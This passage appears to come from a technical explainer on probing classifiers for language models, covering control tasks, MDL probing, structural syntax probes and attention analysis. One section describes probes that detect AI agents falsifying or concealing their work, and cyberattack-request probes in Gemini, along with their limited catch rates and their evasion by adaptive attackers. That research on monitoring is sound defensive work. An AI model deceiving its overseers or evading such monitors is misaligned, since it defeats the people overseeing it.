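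In the probe for subject number, testing on new nouns already helps guard against memorisation. A probe can't learn the random label of a noun that is missing from its training data, so its control accuracy would fall to chance if all the test nouns were new. But a large probe could still combine features in ways that the model doesn't. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake that the linear probe made much less often. They guess that the MLP detected signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them itself.

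*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods used to probe word embeddings for meaning can also predict random information. These methods predict feature norms, which are lists of properties that people associate with things, such as a cabinet having doors. Researchers have taken accurate predictions as evidence that the embeddings contain the corresponding knowledge. In the paper's analysis, however, an upper limit set by the algorithm largely determines the scores, and the mappings from embeddings to features mainly reflect which words lie near each other in the vector space. A higher score on one set of features than on another is therefore not a reliable sign that the embeddings capture that set better.

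Control tasks are an imperfect test of a probe because control accuracy also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only about 20 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot encode random labels, so the probe alone must have learned them. That assumption is doubtful, because a hidden state that clearly identifies the word supplies most of what the control task requires.

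### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They start from the question that probing is meant to answer, which is how much information a hidden state contains about a property, and define this amount as mutual information. Let T be the property and R the hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

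I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, H(T) is exactly 1 bit. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that requires the true probability of each label for each hidden state. A probe q provides an estimate in the form of its cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which the correct label surprises it. The cross-entropy has two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + average KL(p ‖ q)

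The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones, p. It is never negative, so a probe can overstate the remaining uncertainty but never understate it. This gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Suppose subject number has an entropy of 1 bit, a linear probe for it has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, and an MLP probe has a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits. The linear probe shows that the hidden states contain at least 0.6 bits of information about number, and the MLP shows that they contain at least 0.9. The second bound is closer to the true amount, so anyone who wants to know that amount should use the best probe available, however large. The bounds hold for the true average cross-entropy, which researchers have to estimate on new data. Measuring information this way does not distinguish between a probe that learns the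 task and a representation that encodes it.

The argument then takes an awkward turn for probing in general. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence S, and processing can lose information but cannot create it:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" has a plural subject, so the hidden states contain the full bit of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The same reasoning applies to a model with random weights, so a perfect probe would give the same result for a trained model and a random one. Pimentel and colleagues accept that researchers would learn something about English from this result but nothing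 about the model.

They therefore measure a gain, the information in a contextual hidden state minus the information in a context-free vector for the same word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The function c replaces the hidden state with the word's fastText vector, which is the same in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. For labels of dependency relations (subject, object and so on), it did better in all eleven, but by 12.2% at most. The paper concludes that part-of-speech tagging, a standard probing task, is a poor one, because most words' part of speech can be identified without context. By this standard, it is better to probe the hidden state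 at "cabinet" for whether the subject is singular or plural, because the word "cabinet" alone reveals nothing about that.

They also criticise control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a look-up table that stores the training labels. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though people memorise a great deal about the words of their language. Despite the mistake with "Systems", the MLP was the more accurate probe overall, which they think makes its results less likely to mislead. However, Belinkov cites later work by Zhu and Rudzicz that found control tasks and the gain measure almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

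In the six languages where BERT showed no advantage, the estimated gain was slightly negative, which would be impossible with perfect probes. The information was there in principle, but the probes could not learn to extract it from the available data. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. Mutual information does not measure whether the model has done the decrypting, which is closer to what researchers usually want to know.

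### Measuring the effort of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues end by asking for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not attempt one. Voita and Titov (2020) offer one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a probe can predict most labels and Alice has little to send. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

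In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she has no probe, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and they repeat this until the end:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks. The example calculation below uses invented figures for 1,000 sentences. The last column is for a control task that gives each subject noun a random label.

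| Sentences | Training data for the probe | Bits for subject number | Bits for random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 201–500 | First 200 | 60 | 210 |
| 501–1,000 | First 500 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | | 260 | 600 |

Without a probe, each set of labels would take 1,000 bits to encode. With enough training, a probe might eventually predict both sets almost perfectly, and its accuracy would then be similar on each. The code lengths would still differ, because the probe learns to predict grammatical number from a few examples but needs many more to memorise the random labels.

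A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The distributions α and β describe the probe's weights before and after training, so the first term grows with the amount the probe had to learn. The second term is the expected code length of the labels y given the hidden states x.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with ELMo. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control task's random tags, so accuracy alone would suggest that these vectors encode random labels better than parts of speech. The online code was 173 kilobits long for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on these vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks the wrong way round in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. The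 variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On the first contextual layer, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. A probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.8% of words correctly when ELMo had its trained weights and 95.7% when its weights were random. The corresponding code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The trained and untrained models would be equal by the argument from mutual information, so code length reflects a difference that the argument leaves out.

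Code length is a relative measure that depends on the type of probe, how the probe is trained and the dataset. No particular number of bits marks the point at which a model "encodes" a property. A short code length also does not prove that the model uses the property, though Belinkov mentions a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions in line with a property when its code length was short.

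Zhou and Srikumar's method, DirectProbe, clusters hidden states instead of training a classifier. It starts with each labelled hidden state in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap with one that has a different label. If it ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly. For 17 parts of speech, BERT's hidden states formed 17 clusters, while those of RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, formed 1,487. The gaps between clusters also helped to predict which labels a classifier would confuse. In a task on semantic relations between nouns, 20 of the 45 pairs of labels had small gaps, and these pairs accounted for 93% of the errors.

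For subject number, DirectProbe would ideally find two clusters, one singular and one plural. With few sentences, though, this result would not show that the hidden states encode number, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can split almost any 769 points into any two groups, including random ones. Even DirectProbe therefore needs far more examples than dimensions, or a control with shuffled labels.

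Ferreira and colleagues recommend varying the probe's complexity and plotting accuracy and selectivity against it. If accuracy rises while selectivity falls, the probe is probably learning the task itself. They trust comparisons between models more when the same model leads at every level of complexity. They also advise against comparing hidden states of very different sizes, because smaller ones may reach their best accuracy with a simpler probe and look better than they are.

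### Truth, deception and misuse

Researchers now also train probes to predict properties unrelated to grammar, such as whether a statement is true, whether a model is deceiving someone, whether it recognises that it is being tested, and whether a user wants help with an attack. They have a special reason to look inside the model when studying deception, since a deceptive model's own account of its behaviour may be false.

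Deception is harder to label correctly than grammatical number. An annotator can see that "keys" is plural, but has to judge whether an agent's false report was a deception or a mistake. A probe for truth can mislead even when the labels are correct. If the true statements in a training set are like "Keys are made of metal" and the false ones are like "Keys are made of milk", a probe could separate them by how unusual the wording is. Random control labels would not expose this problem, because truth and ordinary wording go together in the data. The researcher would have to test the probe on statements that are true but sound odd, or false but sound familiar.

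*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use tools, trains linear probes to detect falsification, concealment and equivocation. The agents ran on Google's Gemini. The experimenters replayed the records of the agents' work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its hidden states at layer 27. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

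A monitor also needs a threshold at which it raises an alarm, and there the same probe looks much weaker:

| Neutral turns that raise a false alarm | Runs with falsification that the probe catches |
|---|---|
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 1% | 18.9% |

In a system with 100,000 harmless turns a day, the stricter threshold would still produce 1,000 false alarms and miss four out of five falsifying runs. For all three behaviours together, the AUROC was 0.943 and the detection rate at 2% false alarms was 35.9%. Most of the positive examples were falsifications, so the results are weaker evidence about concealment and equivocation. The hidden states came from a model reading another model's record, so the experiment shows that signs of deception are detectable in the record, but not that Gemini's own hidden states mark deception as it happens.

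Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes in a commercial product. It describes probes trained on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell from ordinary security work because network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Probes are appealing because Gemini computes the hidden states anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe on them.

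The main failure was on long prompts. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

If the harmful part of a 10,000-token prompt is ten tokens long, it makes up only a thousandth of this average. Probes that had learned from short prompts therefore did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold. An existing design that learns how much weight to give each token caused too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum:

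score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the hidden state of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each vₕ is a learned direction used to select the highest-scoring token. A short harmful passage now counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. The final probe is a compromise that takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

They tested the probes on data that differed from the training data in several ways. The training data included short prompts and conversations with several turns, but no long prompts, no existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and no attacks from automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that get past the safeguards. The best probes matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe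 with Flash, which handled only the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain, gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. The error rate is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

The new designs solved only the problem of length. Broad generalisation also required more varied training data, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the detector succeeded about as often as before. Google nevertheless put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

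## How structural probes recover syntax trees from word vectors

A probing classifier usually labels one hidden state at a time, but syntax consists largely of relations between words. A structural probe tests whether the distances between hidden states reflect these relations. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, and Graichen and colleagues note that probing became very popular afterwards.

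### Turning a tree into distances

Each link between a word and its head in a dependency tree is called an edge. One word, the root, has no head, so a sentence of six words has five edges. In Universal Dependencies, the edges of "The keys to the cabinet rust" are The–keys, keys–rust, keys–cabinet, to–cabinet and the–cabinet. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path from one to the other:

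| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| keys | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| to | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cabinet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| rust | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the last column, "rust" is closer to "keys" than to its neighbour "cabinet". Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, prove that the table and the tree contain the same information. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 redraws the tree, and the rank order of the distances alone is enough to recover it.

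### The distance probe and the depth probe

The raw distance between two hidden states reflects everything the model stores about the words, including their meaning. Hewitt and Manning therefore learn a matrix B that picks out the part of the space where distance behaves like tree distance. For words i and j with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

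The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares each number and adds up the squares. Training adjusts B, and nothing else, to minimise the average gap between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in a treebank:

loss = Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | tree distance(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here n is the length of the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence, which makes this a fairly strict test.

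Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but they left the reason open. One possible reason can be seen in the example, where "keys" has three neighbours in the tree ("The", "cabinet" and "rust"), each one edge from "keys" and two edges from the others. With plain distances, two points that are 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from each other must lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Squared distances avoid this problem if each edge has its own direction, at right angles to the rest, because Pythagoras' theorem then gives every such pair a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Coenen and colleagues also offered a theoretical justification in 2019, based on how trees fit into Euclidean space.

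To get from predicted distances back to a tree, the researcher computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to do it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and skip any pair that would close a loop. Suppose a probe predicts the following squared distances (invented numbers) and places all other pairs farther apart:

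| Pair | Predicted squared distance | In the predicted tree? | In the true tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the–cabinet | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| The–keys | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| to–cabinet | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| cabinet–rust | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| keys–cabinet | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| keys–rust | 1.4 | No, it would close a loop | Yes |

The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS):

UUAS = true edges that the predicted tree contains ÷ all true edges

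This probe recovers four of the five edges, a score of 80%. It misses the edge between the subject and the verb, which is the only one that matters for agreement.

UUAS does not measure which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning identify the head with a second probe, which learns a separate matrix B so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bh‖², approximates its depth, the number of edges between the word and the root. "Rust" has depth 0, "keys" 1, "The" and "cabinet" 2, and "to" and the second "the" 3. Of two linked words, the one with the smaller depth is the head.

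### Scores for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper sentences. In the results below, the correlation is between the rank orders of the true and predicted distances. The last column gives the share of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

| Source of the vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
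|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Averages of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors after a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
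| BERT large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The baseline in the first row uses only word order, linking each word to the next. It gets almost half the edges in English right, but only two of the five in the cabinet sentence. ELMo's first layer beats its untrained counterpart, the random recurrent layer, by 17 points. Hewitt and Manning inspected the random layer's trees and found that they were mostly simple departures from a chain.

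Structural probes recover syntax trees best from the middle layers of BERT base, which has 12 layers, and from layers a little above the middle of BERT large, which has 24. In BERT large, they recover more edges from layer 15 but order the distances between words better from layer 16.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in B, which sets how many dimensions the transformed vectors have. Scores stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 in BERT base and 1,024 in the other two models. The tree therefore takes up a small part of the vector space.

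They concede that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. Their probe tests a narrower hypothesis, that a single linear map makes all the distances in a sentence come out right. The choice of hypothesis has a large effect on the score. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the matrix B and replaced the loss with one from an older type of parser:

loss = total predicted distance along the true tree − total predicted distance along the minimum spanning tree

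This loss reaches zero when the two trees match, so the probe only has to place linked words near each other and the rest far apart. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, this "perceptron probe" had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. Both probes used the same hidden states and the same number of parameters, so UUAS depends on the probe's training objective as well as on the language model.

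### Variants of the probe

Limisiewicz and Mareček split the matrix into two steps in their orthogonal probe of 2021. A matrix V rotates the space, and a list of weights s then stretches or shrinks each axis:

distance² = ‖s ⊙ V(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The sign ⊙ means that each coordinate is multiplied by its own weight. A rotation preserves all distances, so the weights alone determine which directions count, and a weight near zero means that an axis is irrelevant to the tree. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, found that the orthogonal and original probes gave well-correlated scores across models, so the orthogonal probe helps more with interpreting the geometry than with finding extra syntax.

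Agarwal and colleagues also trained a head-word probe, which uses distances to choose each word's head from the other words and an extra "root" option. The correct head of "keys" is "rust", and the correct choice for "rust" is the root. Because the probe identifies which word is the head, it is scored by the ordinary unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words with the correct head.

None of these probes identifies the type of a relation. In "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", both nouns are one edge from the verb, so the distance probe cannot mark which is the subject. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built a probe for labelled trees in 2022. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the polar probe, a simpler design that matched that probe's performance. It uses distance to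 show whether two words are linked and direction to show how they are linked.

The direction is that of the arrow B(hᵢ − hⱼ) from one linked word to the other. Training adds a second term to the structural loss:

loss = structural loss + λ × average (cos(arrow 1, arrow 2) − target)²

The target is 1 if the two arrows represent the same type of relation and 0 otherwise, so subject arrows should be parallel to each other and at right angles to object arrows. The constant λ, set to 10 in the experiments, weights this term. To classify a new pair, the researcher compares its arrow with the average arrow for each type. Whether the match is positive or negative shows which word is the head.

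On layer 16 of three models, the polar probe distinguished relation types with an average AUC of 95% (chance is 50%), compared with 74% for the structural probe and 80% for the raw hidden states. On a randomly initialised model, the polar probe scored 50%. The polar probe's UUAS on the trained models was about the same as the structural probe's, so capturing relation types did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the recovered trees. The best size was again 128 dimensions.

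Each of these variants learns from annotated trees. Perturbed masking, which Wu and colleagues proposed for BERT in 2020, trains no parameters. The researcher blanks out "rust" and records the hidden state at that position, then does the same with "keys" blanked out as well. The distance between the two hidden states measures how much "keys" influences BERT's representation of the verb. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of influences, and an algorithm links the words that influence each other most. For the cabinet sentence, this takes 21 runs of the model, six with one blank and 15 with two.

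This method has no trained probe that could have learned the trees itself, which removes one of the main doubts about probing. However, one word may influence another for reasons other than syntax. "Cabinet" could affect "keys" simply because the two words often occur together. The method also needs a model that can fill in blanks, and although it builds trees without annotated sentences, scoring those trees still requires them.

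### Large decoders and the cabinet sentence

Decoders are at a disadvantage in these tests. Each token draws only on those to its left, so the hidden state of "rust" has to contain everything about its relation to "keys". The disadvantage shows in the labelled attachment score (LAS), which counts a link only if its direction and type are also correct. With the polar probe, BERT large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 70.2. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each about 20 times as large, scored 62.9 and 60.6.

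Average scores like these don't show which edges a probe gets wrong. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined these errors in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using layer 16 of the same three models. They trained the probes on ordinary English and tested them on both natural sentences and 80,000 generated ones. Having three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that edge by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree, and at depth 10 the probes did no better than the untransformed hidden states. The probes may be biased towards links between neighbouring words because most edges in the training data are of that kind, but the errors could also come from the models or from the assumption that the map is linear.

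In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tends to link both nouns to the verb, and it produces more wrong trees than right ones. The problem was less severe with BERT large. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", a tree can't contain keys–rust, cabinet–rust and keys–cabinet together, because they form a loop, so linking both nouns to the verb means losing the edge between them. If the other edges are right, this tree has a UUAS of 4/5, the same as a tree that misses only the edge between subject and verb, although only the first would be consistent with correct agreement.

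*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about Hewitt and Manning's method, reports an earlier and more optimistic result. Its four example sentences place more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees from BERT large contain errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close throughout, even when the verb has the wrong number. Four sentences and one encoder are a small sample, so the larger test on decoders should carry more weight.

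Diego-Simón and colleagues found that attractors, nouns that differ in number from the subject, make the polar probe's task easier, although they make behavioural tests harder. The probe links subject and verb more accurately in "The keys to the cabinet rust" than in "The keys to the cabinets rust". The likely reason is that the input includes the verb, and "rust" agrees only with "keys" in the first sentence but with both nouns in the second. A structural probe parses a finished sentence rather than choosing the next word, so its errors need not match the model's own.

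Newer decoders show a similar pattern across layers. Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, mainly to compare probe scores with BLiMP accuracy. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) uses the structural probe to check the effect of feeding syntactic structure into a model. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, this raised UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers, and scores on grammaticality tests also improved. The two gains may be connected, but a model that receives trees could easily store them without using them to judge sentences.

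### Can word meaning give the tree away?

A probe might find the edge between "keys" and "rust" from meaning, because keys are the kind of thing that rusts. Its score would then overstate how much syntax the hidden states contain. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense sentences named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They made these by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in treebank sentences with invented English-looking words where they had a suitable one. The cabinet sentence might become "The florps to the drane shink". Function words and regular endings remain, so the tree is the same.

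They trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on the nonsense sentences. Every score fell. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 UUAS points on average but still beat all the baselines. With BERT, it was 20.4 points ahead of context-free word vectors combined with position information.

The structural probe did worse. Its score here was the distance correlation. The baseline was the most common tree for each sentence length, which ignores the words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell slightly below even a plain chain of words (0.580 against 0.584).

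Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but explicitly decline to conclude that the models lack syntax. Training a probe only on normal sentences does not teach it to ignore meaning, because meaning helps it predict the tree. Training it on nonsense sentences as well would be a fairer test, but they did not have enough invented words. Invented words are also unfamiliar to the language model, so its hidden states may be worse for reasons unrelated to the probe. Their test was in English, and *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) extends this kind of nonsense text to other languages.

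A 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues gives a partial answer. If the probes depended on familiar combinations of words, they should fail more often on words that the model finds improbable in context. On natural sentences, improbability had little or no effect on the probes' performance, while distance and depth had a large effect. The researchers therefore expect probes to work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested sentences. But an improbable word is still a real word with a meaning, so this result is weaker evidence than a test on invented words would be.

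Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by subtracting each word's initial embedding from its later hidden states before training the probe. This removes some of the information the model stores about "keys" in every context, but leaves any information the layers have added about the word's meaning in this particular sentence, which may include the fact that keys rust.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that six words can form only 1,296 unlabelled trees, and that some are far more common than others, so a probe can raise its score considerably by favouring the common ones. Adding directions and the 36 relation types they count in Universal Dependencies raises the number of possible trees to about 470 billion. Success on labelled trees, such as the polar probe's, is therefore harder to explain by such guessing.

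### Treebanks, theories and trees

A structural probe must be trained on sentences that someone has already parsed. The polar probe's training set, for example, has 11,827 annotated English sentences, and many languages have no parsed dataset that large. Like other trained probes, a structural probe can detect only a structure that the researcher has chosen in advance.

The annotation follows a particular theory of grammar. Hewitt and Manning used Stanford Dependencies, in which "cabinet" attaches to "to" and "to" attaches to "keys", so "cabinet" is three edges from the verb instead of two. A probe that recovered the Universal Dependencies tree perfectly would score 4/5 against the Stanford tree. Hewitt and Manning chose distances partly to reduce the effect of such differences, because schemes that assign different heads to a phrase still place roughly the same words close together. Phrase-structure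 grammars, which group words into nested phrases, would require a different set of distances.

The property also has to form a tree, or at least a graph whose distances a linear map could reproduce. Even syntactic relations do not always form a tree. In "The keys seem to rust", "keys" is in a sense the subject of both verbs, which gives it two heads, and a tree allows only one. Researchers need an ordinary classifier for properties that involve no distances between words, such as whether a noun is plural or a statement is true.

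## What attention weights show and what they leave out

Attention weights link pairs of words, much as a syntax tree does, but the model produces them itself, so researchers don't have to train a probe. If the model has attention and the software returns the weights, a researcher can run a sentence through the model and see which words each head weights most heavily, but it is harder to say what a large weight means.

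### One row of weights

When a head updates token i, the weight it gives to token j is:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query vector of token i, kⱼ is the key vector of token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector (64 in the small version of BERT). The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. With invented dot products, the row for "rust" looks like this:

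| Token | Dot product with the query of "rust" | Divided by √64 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| keys | 32 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.806 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| cabinet | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.109 |
| rust | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.040 |
| Sum | | | 67.71 | 1.000 |

The exponential exaggerates differences between scores, so "keys" has twice the score of "cabinet" but more than seven times the weight. In a decoder, the sum covers only the current token and those to its left, so the row for "cabinet" has five entries instead of six.

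### Ways of reading the weights

The simplest way to read the weights is a heat map, which shades each word according to its weight. Heat maps are good for spotting patterns, but BERT-base has 144 heads, so it produces 144 maps per sentence. Someone who looks through them all will probably find one that fits almost any theory.

A stricter method treats each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. The word with the largest weight counts as the head's prediction, so the row above predicts that "rust" belongs with "keys". Repeating this over a treebank gives each head an accuracy score for each grammatical relation. If the tokenizer splits a word, the researcher first adds the weights going to its pieces and averages the weights coming from them.

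Researchers can also build whole parse trees, either by linking words that have the largest weights between them or by training a small parser on the weights. With a trained parser, as with other trained probes, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the weights and how much the parser learned in training.

### Heads that match grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, scored all 144 heads on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their baseline used position alone. It always guessed the word at a fixed offset, such as one place to the right, and they chose the best offset for each relation. These are some of the results:

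| Link | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | "the" to "cabinet" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | "keys" to "lost" in "lost the keys" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object | "to" to "cabinet" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifier to noun | "car" to "keys" in "car keys" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Preposition to the word it modifies | "to" to "keys" | 66.7 | 61.8 |
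| Subject to verb | "keys" to "rust" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads specialise, but no single head captures syntax as a whole. One head links noun modifiers to their nouns 70% of the time, but a baseline that always guesses the next word does equally well. The subject–verb link, which agreement depends on, is among the weaker results. The best head misses it in more than 40% of cases, although it beats the baseline, which would wrongly link "keys" to "to".

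For nearly all the relations Clark and colleagues list, the best results came from the dependent word attending to its syntactic head, as when "keys" attends to "rust". They suggest that this is because each word has only one head but may have several dependents. In a decoder, an English subject cannot attend to its verb, because the verb comes later, so the attention heads for subjects in GPT-2 attend from the verb back to the subject.

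One BERT head also does well on coreference, which means working out which expressions refer to the same thing. It picked a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for a rule that matches the main word of each phrase and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules. Other heads attend by position rather than grammar. Four put over half their attention weight on the previous token, and five on the next.

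Clark and colleagues then combined the heads in a small parser. Its simplest version estimates the probability that word i is the head word of word j:

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ))

The sum runs over the attention heads k, and only the numbers wₖ and uₖ are learned. They determine how much the parser relies on each attention head in each direction. This version found the correct head word for 61% of words, only three points better than a small network that used context-free word vectors and the distance between words, without any input from BERT. When the parser could also use word vectors to decide which attention heads to rely on for each pair of words, it reached 77%. The same parser scored 30% with attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, so most of its success depended on what BERT had learned.

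### The dispute over attention as explanation

Finding a head that links determiners to nouns is different from explaining a particular prediction. Many papers had nevertheless used attention heat maps as explanations, on the assumption that the words with large weights were responsible for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption.

They did not use transformers. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks were classifying texts such as film reviews and medical records, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For a yes-or-no classification, the model computes:

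prediction = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state of word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ is the same function as in a linear probe.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change in a word changes the output, and with the effect of deleting the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.67 in a simpler model that processed each word without its context.

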